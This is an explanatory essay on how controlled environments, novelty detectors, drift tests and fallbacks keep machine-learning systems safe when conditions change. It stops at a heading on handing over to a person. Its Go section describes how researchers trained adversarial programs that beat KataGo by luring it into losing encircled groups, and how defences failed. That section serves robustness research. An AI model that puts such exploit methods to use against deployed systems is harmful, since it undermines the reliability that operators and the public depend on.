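In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) uses "enveloping" to mean fitting the surroundings to a machine's limited abilities. One of his examples is the dishwasher, which sprays hot water inside a closed box while racks hold the dishes in place. It can't pick up a plate, look for dried egg and scrub, but it works because someone designed the box around what a spray can do. In Floridi's account, enveloping replaces a task that needs skill with one that may need many more steps but hardly any skill, which suits computers well.

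Floridi thought the same was happening outside factories. He argued that driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had become better suited to them, not because of a breakthrough in machine intelligence.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer offers a rule of thumb for where this should work, the stable world principle. He expects complex algorithms such as deep neural networks to do better than people in well-defined situations where tomorrow will be like today, such as chess and Go. For unstable problems, such as predicting the spread of a new virus, he recommends simple rules that use one or two important cues. In an interview with Fractal, an AI company, he said there was no evidence that deep learning does better than such rules under uncertainty.

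Stability is probably a matter of degree, and city streets have enough of it for some purposes. City traffic is full of uncertainty, but Waymo's cars, which depend on large learned models, have had far fewer serious crashes there than human drivers. Nobody rebuilt the streets for them, although they use detailed maps and remote staff.

### What each kind of control removes

Engineers control an environment by removing particular sources of variation, and each method leaves others in place.

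| Setting | What the operator controls | Variation removed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced robot cell | A gate that stops the robot when it opens, clamps for the parts | People within reach, the position of each part | Worn grippers, a new product |
| Warehouse with floor markers | Codes on the floor, identical shelves, no walkers in the robot area | Doubt about where the robot is, odd shelf shapes, pedestrians | Dirty codes, fallen goods |
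| Driverless metro | A track that crosses no road, doors along the platform | People and vehicles on the track | Wet rails, passengers who block the doors |
| Automated mine | Private roads, a position transmitter on every vehicle | Unknown vehicles and unannounced movements | Dust, mud, roads that move as digging proceeds |
| Automated port | A fenced yard, standard containers | The shape of the cargo, people on foot | Wind, damaged containers |
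| Factory inspection | A closed box with a fixed lamp and camera | Changes in light, distance and angle | An ageing lamp, a new surface finish |
| Standard medical imaging | The patient's position, the view, the exposure | Differences in how staff take the picture | Patients, illnesses, machines |
| Fixed input format | Menus, set units, compulsory fields | Spelling, wording and units | What people mean by each option |

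Some of these methods work on a very large scale. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed one million robots across more than 300 sites, though the total includes newer models that can move among staff and so don't depend on an area without people. According to the International Association of Public Transport, the total length of fully automated metro lines worldwide passed 1,000 km in 2018.

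If a metro's builders leave a source of variation in place, staff may have to manage it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, points out in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that driverless trains have elaborate safeguards to keep people off the track, such as the glass walls on airport platforms. A reader objected that London's Docklands Light Railway runs self-driving trains past open platforms. Brooks replied that a staff member rides on every train and controls the doors. The operator saved the cost of the walls but has to pay staff to do part of what the walls would have done.

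The gain from control can be large even when the model stays the same. Suppose a factory camera measures the brightness of metal parts. Good parts read 100 on average and scratched ones 94, so the program rejects everything below 97. Parts of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 1, and daylight from the windows adds variation with a standard deviation of 5. The two combine to

$$\sqrt{1^2+5^2}\approx5.1$$

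If the readings follow a normal distribution, the program misjudges about 28% of parts. In a closed box with a steady lamp, the light might vary by only 0.5, which would reduce the combined variation to about 1.1 and the share of misjudged parts to about 0.4%.

### What still changes inside

Now suppose the lamp ages and gives 3% less light. Good parts read 97 on average, and the program rejects half of them, though a person looking into the box would hardly notice the difference. The same would happen with a learned model trained only on images taken when the lamp was new. Strict control makes the training data uniform, so the data lacks the variation that returns when the control slips. The factory can reduce this risk by taking some of the training images with the lamp turned up or down.

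New products and replacement parts cause similar problems. The National Academies describe a learned robot grasping system whose success rate drops drastically when the scene or the gripper's shape changes. A factory that replaces a worn gripper with a slightly different one has changed the task, even if it keeps the same fence, clamps and lamp.

Staff habits are harder to keep stable. A form can require a date of birth, but a clerk who doesn't know it may enter 1 January, and a model may then learn to associate that birthday with unusual records. Similarly, an imaging protocol can specify how a patient stands for a chest X-ray, but not which patients a hospital treats or which machine it uses for the sickest.

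### Who pays for the control?

The operator pays for fences and platform doors, and in a warehouse it can train staff to work around the machines. On a public street, the people whose behaviour would have to change don't work for the operator and may never use its service.

In 2018 a reporter for The Verge asked Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who ran a fund that invested in a self-driving start-up, whether driverless cars could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many could if the person was in a pedestrian crossing. But he said the industry should "partner with the government to ask people to be lawful and considerate" rather than build AI for such cases. He also told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that people had always adapted to new kinds of transport. They learned not to stand in front of trains, and they drive more carefully near school buses because children may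 run out.

Brooks was so surprised that he pretended to believe someone else must have said it. The great promise of driverless cars, he wrote, had been an end to traffic deaths, but it now depended on everyone else changing their behaviour. If people could change that easily, they could already prevent the 35,000 annual deaths on American roads without new cars. But people still drive drunk even though it is illegal. He added that the people who would have to adapt were not the customers, so they would take on the risk for someone else's benefit.

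Ng's idea has some historical precedent. The historian Peter Norton told the Los Angeles Times that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States because car makers lobbied for it in the early 1920s, largely to avoid strict speed limits and other rules. Another interviewee, the head of a start-up that models pedestrian behaviour, compared Ng's idea to German and Austrian road safety campaigns of the 1960s. Pedestrian deaths in Germany fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016, but cars, roads and medicine also improved over those decades, so the decline can't all be attributed to the campaigns.

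Ng's own examples support his argument less well. The school bus rule puts the duty on drivers, who create the danger, while Ng wanted to put it on pedestrians. Railways don't rely on good behaviour alone, as Brooks's trains show. The debate began after an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road away from a crossing. A preliminary federal report said that the sensors had detected her, but the software had discounted the signal as a probable false alarm, so the death was not simply a case of unpredictable behaviour. If pedestrians had been more obedient, the fault would have shown up less often, but it would still have needed repair.

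Control that mostly works can also make the remaining rare cases more dangerous. Suppose 1% of the pedestrians a car meets cross away from a crossing, and the car mishandles 1% of those, or one pedestrian in 10,000 overall. A campaign then cuts the share who cross away from a crossing to one in 10,000. The car now has far fewer examples of them to learn from, so suppose it mishandles 20% of these pedestrians. The overall rate improves fivefold, to one in 50,000, but the car is 20 times as likely as before to mishandle anyone who still crosses in the wrong place, perhaps a small child or a tourist who never heard of the campaign.

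Uber and Waymo both said in 2018 that they wanted cars that could handle the world as it is. Waymo's safety record has since supported that aim, on streets where pedestrians were not trained to behave differently around driverless cars. Brooks had expected companies to confine driverless cars to set areas rather than accept poor safety around people. Waymo does confine its cars to set areas, but these include ordinary city streets.

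### Go: the same rules and an unfamiliar game

Go is about as controlled as an environment can be. Two players place stones on a grid of 361 points and capture stones by surrounding them, and neither weather nor wear affects the game. *The Un-Modeled World* (Fagan, 2022) uses Go to explain why learning needs a stable context. If the champion Ke Jie changed the rules so that players could capture stones only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it retrained. This suggests that a program should be safe as long as the rules stay the same.

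Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that it isn't. They attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the current position. Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It had access to the network's output for any position, but not to the numbers inside the network. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones, up to the strongest.

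The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker that won without the passing trick. It beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps before each move, which made it much stronger than any human. At ten million steps a move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

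The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo with one trick, which *Adversarial policies in Go* describes. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo form a ring around them, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses them, often until one move before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it by hand to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

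KataGo's developer explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attempts to repair it. Rings rarely form when KataGo plays itself, so it gets too little data to learn them well. They also come in a huge number of varieties, which differ in size, the space inside the ring and the state of the surrounding groups.

Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because almost every position is missing. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, and KataGo's volunteers have generated about 5.4 billion rows of training data. KataGo plays most new positions superbly because what it learned from others carries over. That learning carries over badly to positions with rings, and a test on ordinary games would hardly reveal this. If a ring decided one self-play game in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing one. The attacker deliberately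 creates one in nearly every game it plays, which is a very pure form of covariate shift.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further against the repaired version, and it won 47% of 400 games using a slightly different ring.

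Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against newly trained attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own practice with rings. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which the attacker and KataGo took turns learning from each other. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods.

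| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move by the defender | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings (December 2023 version) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
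| Nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won most games against a moderate search but almost none against a deeper one. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo could beat the attackers it had already met. But what it learned from one ring didn't transfer well to the next, though people find the variants about equally easy to deal with. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but in the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence.

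In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo trained with this rule, and its input marks the forbidden moves. According to its developer, the rule makes no difference in almost all positions, and the network seems to have learned to ignore it. So a model may not learn every rule, even when the rules are complete and fixed.

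In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that the attack's chance of success fell from 70.44% to 23.91% when they combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, which came from an attacker trained against KataGo. They did not test the new network against an attacker trained to beat it, which is the test that Tseng and colleagues' defences failed.

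KataGo's *Extra Networks* page mentions training to fix blind spots that was still under way in 2025. In August 2026, the main project began switching to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the old ones, but the 78% in the table is a good reason not to assume that they are safe from rings.

The Go results show that a closed world limits what can happen, but that the training data may still contain very little of it. They don't mean that warehouses and metros are about to fail, because most controlled sites have no opponent who studies the system for weaknesses. Twenty identical robots on a warehouse floor with 1,000 marked squares can stand in more than $10^{41}$ different arrangements, and ordinary operation produces only a tiny, rather uniform selection of them. If the company installs new scheduling software that sends robots wherever they save the most time,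 the software may crowd them into patterns that are rare in the model's training data, even though nobody intended an attack. The company could look for such patterns in advance, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, by training a program in simulation to choose orders that jam the floor.

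## How can a deployed system detect change, and what should it do then?

A search in simulation finds only the patterns that the simulator can produce. To find others, the robot company has to watch its robots at work. It can check whether each image looks unlike the training data (novelty detection), test whether the stream of images as a whole has changed (drift monitoring), and count the robots' mistakes.

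### Scoring a single image

Engineers usually build a novelty detector from the network that already does the task. The network's inner layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, its features, and the last layer turns $z$ into a score $\ell_k$ for each possible answer. The simplest novelty score is the network's confidence, meaning its highest probability:

$$\max_k \hat{p}(k\mid x)$$

Image classifiers tend to assign lower confidence to unfamiliar images. Engineers pick a confidence threshold that, say, 95% of familiar images pass, and flag any image that scores below it.

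Confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose an image gets scores of 10, 2 and 1 for driving on, steering round and waiting, and another gets 5, −3 and −4. The confidence is 99.95% both times, although the lower scores suggest that the second image contains much less of what the network normally responds to. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

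$$E(x)=-T\ln\sum_k e^{\ell_k/T}$$

With the constant $T$ at its usual value of 1, the two images have energies of about −10 and −5, and a higher energy means a less familiar image. In a real example from the paper, a network trained on ten kinds of small photographs gave a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar image and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

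Distance scores use the features directly. The Mahalanobis distance compares $z$ with the average features $\mu_k$ of each known class:

$$d(x)=\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary around their class averages. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A gap of 5 adds 25 to the distance in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

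### How well current detectors do

Researchers commonly report how many novel images a detector misses when its threshold wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. The table gives recent results. The results for plain confidence come from *AOE* (2026) and cover CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, image collections with ten and a hundred classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector that compares each image with written names of things inside and outside the known classes. The familiar images in that test came from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with a thousand classes.

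| Detector | Familiar images | Novel images | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | CIFAR-10 | Similar to the familiar ones | 48% |
| Confidence | CIFAR-10 | Very different | 32% |
| Confidence | CIFAR-100 | Similar to the familiar ones | 55% |
| Confidence | CIFAR-100 | Very different | 59% |
| Image and text | ImageNet-1k | Similar objects (NINCO) | 61% |
| Image and text | ImageNet-1k | Textures | 18% |
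| Best supervised model and detector | ImageNet-1k | Fi-ImageNet-1k | 64% |

The last row comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), a study that found novel images inside ImageNet itself. An earlier team had rechecked the collection's 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed that 655 of these show something identifiable outside those classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". They tried many models, including ones that use text, and every combination missed at least 51% of the 655.

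This is a hard test, since each of these images had already fooled a person. It is also fairer than most benchmarks because all the images come from the same source. Most benchmarks take their novel images from a different collection, so a detector can score well by picking up differences in how people chose or processed the pictures.

A detector that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the best detector depends on which kind of images are familiar. Performance also depends on the type of fault. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect, but the results for delayed readings needed careful interpretation. This is plausible, because a late reading can look normal on its own.

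### Training a detector on examples from outside

If the company can guess what novel images will look like, it can train on some. Liu and colleagues adjusted a network by adding two penalties to its usual loss:

$$\max(0,E(x_{\text{in}})-m_{\text{in}})^2+\max(0,m_{\text{out}}-E(x_{\text{out}}))^2$$

The first penalises familiar images whose energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises outside examples whose energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. Before this extra training, the network trained on ten kinds of photograph missed 51% of novel images when using confidence to detect them and 33% when using energy, averaged over six sets. After the extra training, it missed 3.3% using energy.

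Later work gives good reasons to doubt that such gains hold for other kinds of novelty. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors on novel images and tested each one in two ways: on further images from a collection it had been fitted on, and on a collection it had never seen. A simple linear detector for ImageNet had an AUC of 0.989 in the first test and 0.917 in the second. For CIFAR-100 the AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.747, which is worse than the 0.808 of a score that uses no novel images at all. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. (Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did no such harm.)

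Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show the same limit on a small scale in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "something else" class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. In another experiment, training a network to give uncertain predictions on outside examples cut its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in changed conditions. For the robot, that loss could outweigh the benefit, because the company wants it to cope with rain as well as flag it.

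The National Academies call collecting novel inputs paradoxical, because anyone who has such inputs will usually want to train the main model on them. They suggest varying known dimensions instead, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. This surrounds the training data with examples, but only along dimensions that someone thought to vary.

### Why a new object can look familiar

Confidence, energy and distance are all calculated from the features $z$. Two images with the same features therefore get the same three scores, and no threshold can separate them. The National Academies describe deep networks as "lazy" because they learn to represent only what their training task requires. In a dry warehouse, the robot's network could learn to choose between driving on, steering round and waiting without distinguishing still water from smooth concrete. A flooded underpass may therefore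 have nearly the same features as an empty aisle.

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether distances in its feature space could identify dogs as novel. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training task had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats.

Larger networks detect novel images better because they learn more features. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on features from both familiar and novel images, to see how well any detector could do with those features. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUC on a difficult set was at least 0.05 short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might have separated more of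 the images. However, their classifier was trained on the novel images, which no real detector gets to see in advance.

A low score often reflects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A pedestrian half hidden behind a van may therefore trigger a false alarm, while a strange machine next to an ordinary pedestrian may trigger no alarm because the pedestrian's familiar features keep the score high.

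Measuring the network's uncertainty more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Engineers often train several copies and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. But the copies can also disagree about a familiar image because it is ambiguous, or agree about a novel one that looks clear. As the amount of familiar training data grows, the copies tend to agree more, even on novel images, so Li and colleagues expect disagreement to become a weaker sign of novelty.

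A system can also model the density of familiar inputs and flag improbable ones. Li and colleagues note that the right rule for flagging inputs also depends on how novel inputs are distributed, which nobody knows. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and novel ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact density of familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing that novel inputs tend to be higher than familiar ones.

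### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked when a method that sees only familiar data is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as the data grow. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and novel data. Suppose 10% of familiar images show what looks like a cardboard box, and half of all novel images look the same because a rival's new delivery machines resemble boxes. Every other image is easy to classify. If a share $\alpha$ of all images is novel, accepting the box-like images as familiar produces an error rate of $0.5\alpha$, and flagging them as novel produces $0.1(1-\alpha)$. Accepting them is therefore better only when $\alpha$ is below 1/6. Because the training data contain no novel images, the company cannot learn $\alpha$ from them, however much data it collects.

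Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when novel inputs don't overlap with familiar ones. This happens if the available detectors have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension) but can accept infinitely many different inputs, and at least one detector would flag any given input. Roughly, a finite training set always leaves room for novel inputs to go unnoticed. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that the result helps little in practice.

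The results are less bleak if something restricts the kinds of novelty that can occur. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images whose content and style differ clearly from the familiar ones, but they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to the AUC. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more positive conclusions in several cases by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions involved. An engineer who doesn't know those distributions still can't tell when there is enough data.

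Engineers can measure a detector's performance on novel inputs held back from training. The National Academies suggest training with more and more known novelties and extrapolating the error rate. But this assumes that the known novelties are representative of future ones, and the Academies find that nobody can check this before deployment.

### Rare novelties and false alarms

Suppose the company has an excellent detector that catches 95% of novel images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. One image in 10,000 is novel. In a million images there are 100 novel ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is about 50,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

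$$\frac{95}{95+49{,}995}\approx0.19\%$$

or about one in 527. If the detector missed 64% of novel images, as the best supervised combination did on Fi-ImageNet-1k, only 36 of the alarms would be real.

A robot that takes ten images a second takes a million in about 28 hours. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds. If someone needed ten seconds to check each alarm, one robot would keep five people busy around the clock. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01%, and a threshold that strict would miss many more novelties.

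The robot could reduce false alarms by combining images. If it raised an alarm only after three flagged images in a row, and the errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about 125 per million and real detections to 86. But the errors are probably not independent, since a shiny puddle that triggers the detector in one image will probably trigger it in the next. The company would do better to combine views from different angles or sensors.

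### Testing whether the stream has changed

A single dark image means little, but a thousand images that are darker than usual probably mean that something has changed. Drift monitoring compares a batch of recent inputs with a batch of old ones. For a single quantity such as brightness, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

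$$D=\max_b\left|F_{\text{old}}(b)-F_{\text{new}}(b)\right|$$

Here $F(b)$ is the share of images with brightness at most $b$. With 1,000 images in each batch, a gap above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. If 30% of the old images and 40% of the new ones are darker than some value, the gap is at least 0.10 and the test raises an alarm.

A company that tests 100 features at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms per batch. It can limit the total risk to 5% by testing each feature at the 0.05% level, though it will then miss smaller changes. Separate tests also can't reveal a new combination of features, such as rain that now falls at night. The maximum mean discrepancy can, because it compares whole images:

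$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two images are, $x$ and $x'$ are old images, and $y$ and $y'$ are new ones. If the average similarity is 0.50 among old images, 0.52 among new images and 0.45 between an old image and a new one, the result is $0.50 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.45 = 0.12$. To judge whether that is large, engineers mix the old and new images, divide them at random many times, and count how often the result is at least as high.

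Such tests lose power when each image has millions of pixels. In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton compared several ways of reducing images to fewer numbers before testing. The best approach overall was to run simple tests on the outputs of a classifier already trained for the task. Like novelty detection, this approach misses changes that don't affect the classifier's outputs.

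Another method is to train a new classifier to tell old images from new ones. If nothing has changed, it can only guess. On 1,000 images held out of training, half of them old, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points, so accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. Engineers can then look at the images that the classifier classified with the most confidence to see what has changed. They should hold out whole days instead of single frames, or the classifier will succeed just by recognising particular streets.

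All of these tests can raise an alarm over a harmless change. For instance, any rainy day differs from the average of the past year. Comparing it with earlier rainy days removes one source of needless alarms.

### Testing every day without constant false alarms

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, so a company that runs one every day will get about 18 false alarms a year. Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence in a way that stays valid however often someone checks it.

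One kind of sequential test works like a bet. Suppose the novelty detector normally flags 5% of images, and the company wants to know if this rises to 10%. It starts with one imaginary pound. Every flagged image multiplies the money by $0.10/0.05=2$, and every other image multiplies it by $0.90/0.95\approx0.947$. While the true rate is 5%, the money neither grows nor shrinks on average, because

$$0.05\times2+0.95\times0.947\approx1$$

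The mathematician Jean Ville proved that the chance that the money in such a fair bet ever reaches $1/\alpha$ pounds is at most $\alpha$. If the company raises the alarm at 20 pounds, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the robot's whole life. If the rate is 10% from the start, the money typically reaches 20 pounds after about 145 images.

This bet reacts slowly if the change comes late. After 1,000 ordinary images, the money will typically have shrunk to less than a millionth of a pound, and it then takes around 950 images to recover and raise the alarm. CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, never lets the money fall below its starting value. Its guarantee is weaker, because false alarms will happen eventually, but the company can choose how rare they are. If the company sets the alarm at a million pounds, there will be at least a million images between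 false alarms on average, and CUSUM will detect the rise to 10% after about 670 images.

Both calculations assume that images are independent and that the normal rate is 5%. One wet afternoon can produce hundreds of flagged images in a row, so counting one result per street or per hour would be safer.

### Counting errors when the answers arrive late

It is better to monitor errors than inputs, since a change that causes no errors may not matter. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas designed sequential tests for this purpose in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022). Their tests raise an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the error rate has risen by more than the operator's chosen tolerance.

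Measuring a system's error rate requires correct labels, which can be difficult to get. Suppose staff label 50 randomly chosen images a day, and the robot's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The same betting method needs about 380 labels to detect the change, which takes eight days. If the labels arrive a month late, the alarm comes nearly six weeks after the change. A lender may have to wait years to learn whether people repay their loans.

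The sample has to be random. If the company relies on complaints, it will hear about collisions but seldom about times the robot waited for no reason. Similarly, doctors who mainly test the patients a model has flagged may never discover the cases it missed.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of the error rate uses the model's own probabilities. If its average confidence on this week's images is 93%, the company might expect 7% of its predictions to be wrong. This works only if the probabilities are still accurate in the new conditions, and a change of environment tends to make them less accurate.

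Saurabh Garg and colleagues suggested a correction in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). The company finds the confidence level that 2% of its labelled warehouse images fall below, using 2% because that is the error rate there. If that level is 71% and 9% of pavement images fall below it, the estimated error rate on the pavement is 9%. The researchers found that this method gave better estimates than earlier ones in their tests, but they also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift.

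If only the mix of answers has changed (label shift), there is a sounder method, which Zachary Lipton and colleagues published in 2018. In the warehouse, the robot's model recognises 80% of the images that call for waiting and wrongly says "wait" for 1% of the rest. If waiting is right in a share $\pi$ of cases, the model will say "wait" in a share

$$m=0.80\,\pi+0.01\,(1-\pi)$$

When $\pi$ is 5%, $m$ is about 5%. Before Christmas the company sees $m$ rise to 40.5%. Without labelling any new images, it can solve for $\pi$ and get 50%, which means an error rate of 10.5%. But if the cause is a dirty lens that makes empty aisles look blocked, the estimate is badly wrong, because the images that go with each answer have changed.

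No estimate of this kind can detect pure concept shift. If the town decides that robots must now wait at white stripes, the images stay the same and so does everything the company can calculate from them.

### Intervals that adjust to their own mistakes

When the right answers do arrive quickly, the system can use them to correct its uncertainty estimates. Suppose the robot predicts how many seconds people will take to clear its path, then measures the actual time moments later. Conformal prediction uses past errors to put an interval around the next prediction. The company sorts the last 999 errors by size and takes the 900th smallest, say 3 seconds. The interval is then the prediction plus or minus 3 seconds. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 errors, the interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the actual time.

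The calculation doesn't require a good model, but it does require that the order of the errors carries no information. If people start to dawdle, recent errors will be larger than old ones and the interval will miss too often. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès dealt with this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$ and updates it after every answer:

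$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the method settles at one miss in every ten intervals.

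The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data behave. When $\alpha_t$ falls to zero or below, the interval becomes unlimited and can't miss. When it reaches 1, the interval is empty and always misses. So $\alpha_t$ can never stray outside the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma}$$

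and therefore

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With a starting value of $\alpha_1=0.1$, the miss rate over 1,000 rounds must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, even if someone deliberately changes the environment to make the predictions fail.

This guarantee covers only the long-run average. A method that gave an unlimited interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would also miss exactly 10%, but it would be useless. The misses could also fall mostly on one group, such as people in wheelchairs, who may take longer to move. The robot can still act sensibly on an unlimited interval, however. Starting from 0.1, three misses in a row push $\alpha_t$ below zero, which makes the interval unlimited. The robot then has no basis for planning ahead and should wait until the path is clear.

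### What to do after an alarm

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an update strategy that developers prepare before deployment. The strategy sets out the immediate action for each kind of alert, how to assess the alert's impact, and how to fix the cause.

Whether a robot should act immediately on an alarm depends on how disruptive the action is as well as how reliable the alarm is. When one alarm in 527 is real, a response is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than 527 times as bad as the disruption it causes. Slowing down for a moment could easily meet that threshold if it keeps the robot from hitting a child, but stopping to call for help may not. With one false alarm every two seconds, even slowing down each time would keep the robot from ever reaching full speed.

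The National Academies recommend that a system act cautiously while it gathers more sensor data. A car could turn up its headlights to see an object better, and should keep a very large distance from an unfamiliar object that looks able to move. Slowing down also leaves more time to react and shortens the stopping distance. A robot that takes half a second to respond and brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, needs about 2.2 metres to stop from 6 km/h and 0.8 metres from 3 km/h.

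If caution isn't enough, the system needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the model. In the Simplex architecture, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over from a more capable one before the system reaches a state in which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe. For the robot, the fallback could be a bumper sensor and a rule to stop within a fixed distance. Timing matters most, because a robot travelling at 6 km/h will hit an obstacle that the novelty detector first flags 1.5 metres away, even if the fallback works perfectly.

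Stopping is a safe fallback on most pavements but not on a level crossing, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. Some fallbacks should therefore begin before any alarm, as when Waymo suspends its service because a storm is forecast.

### Handing over to a person

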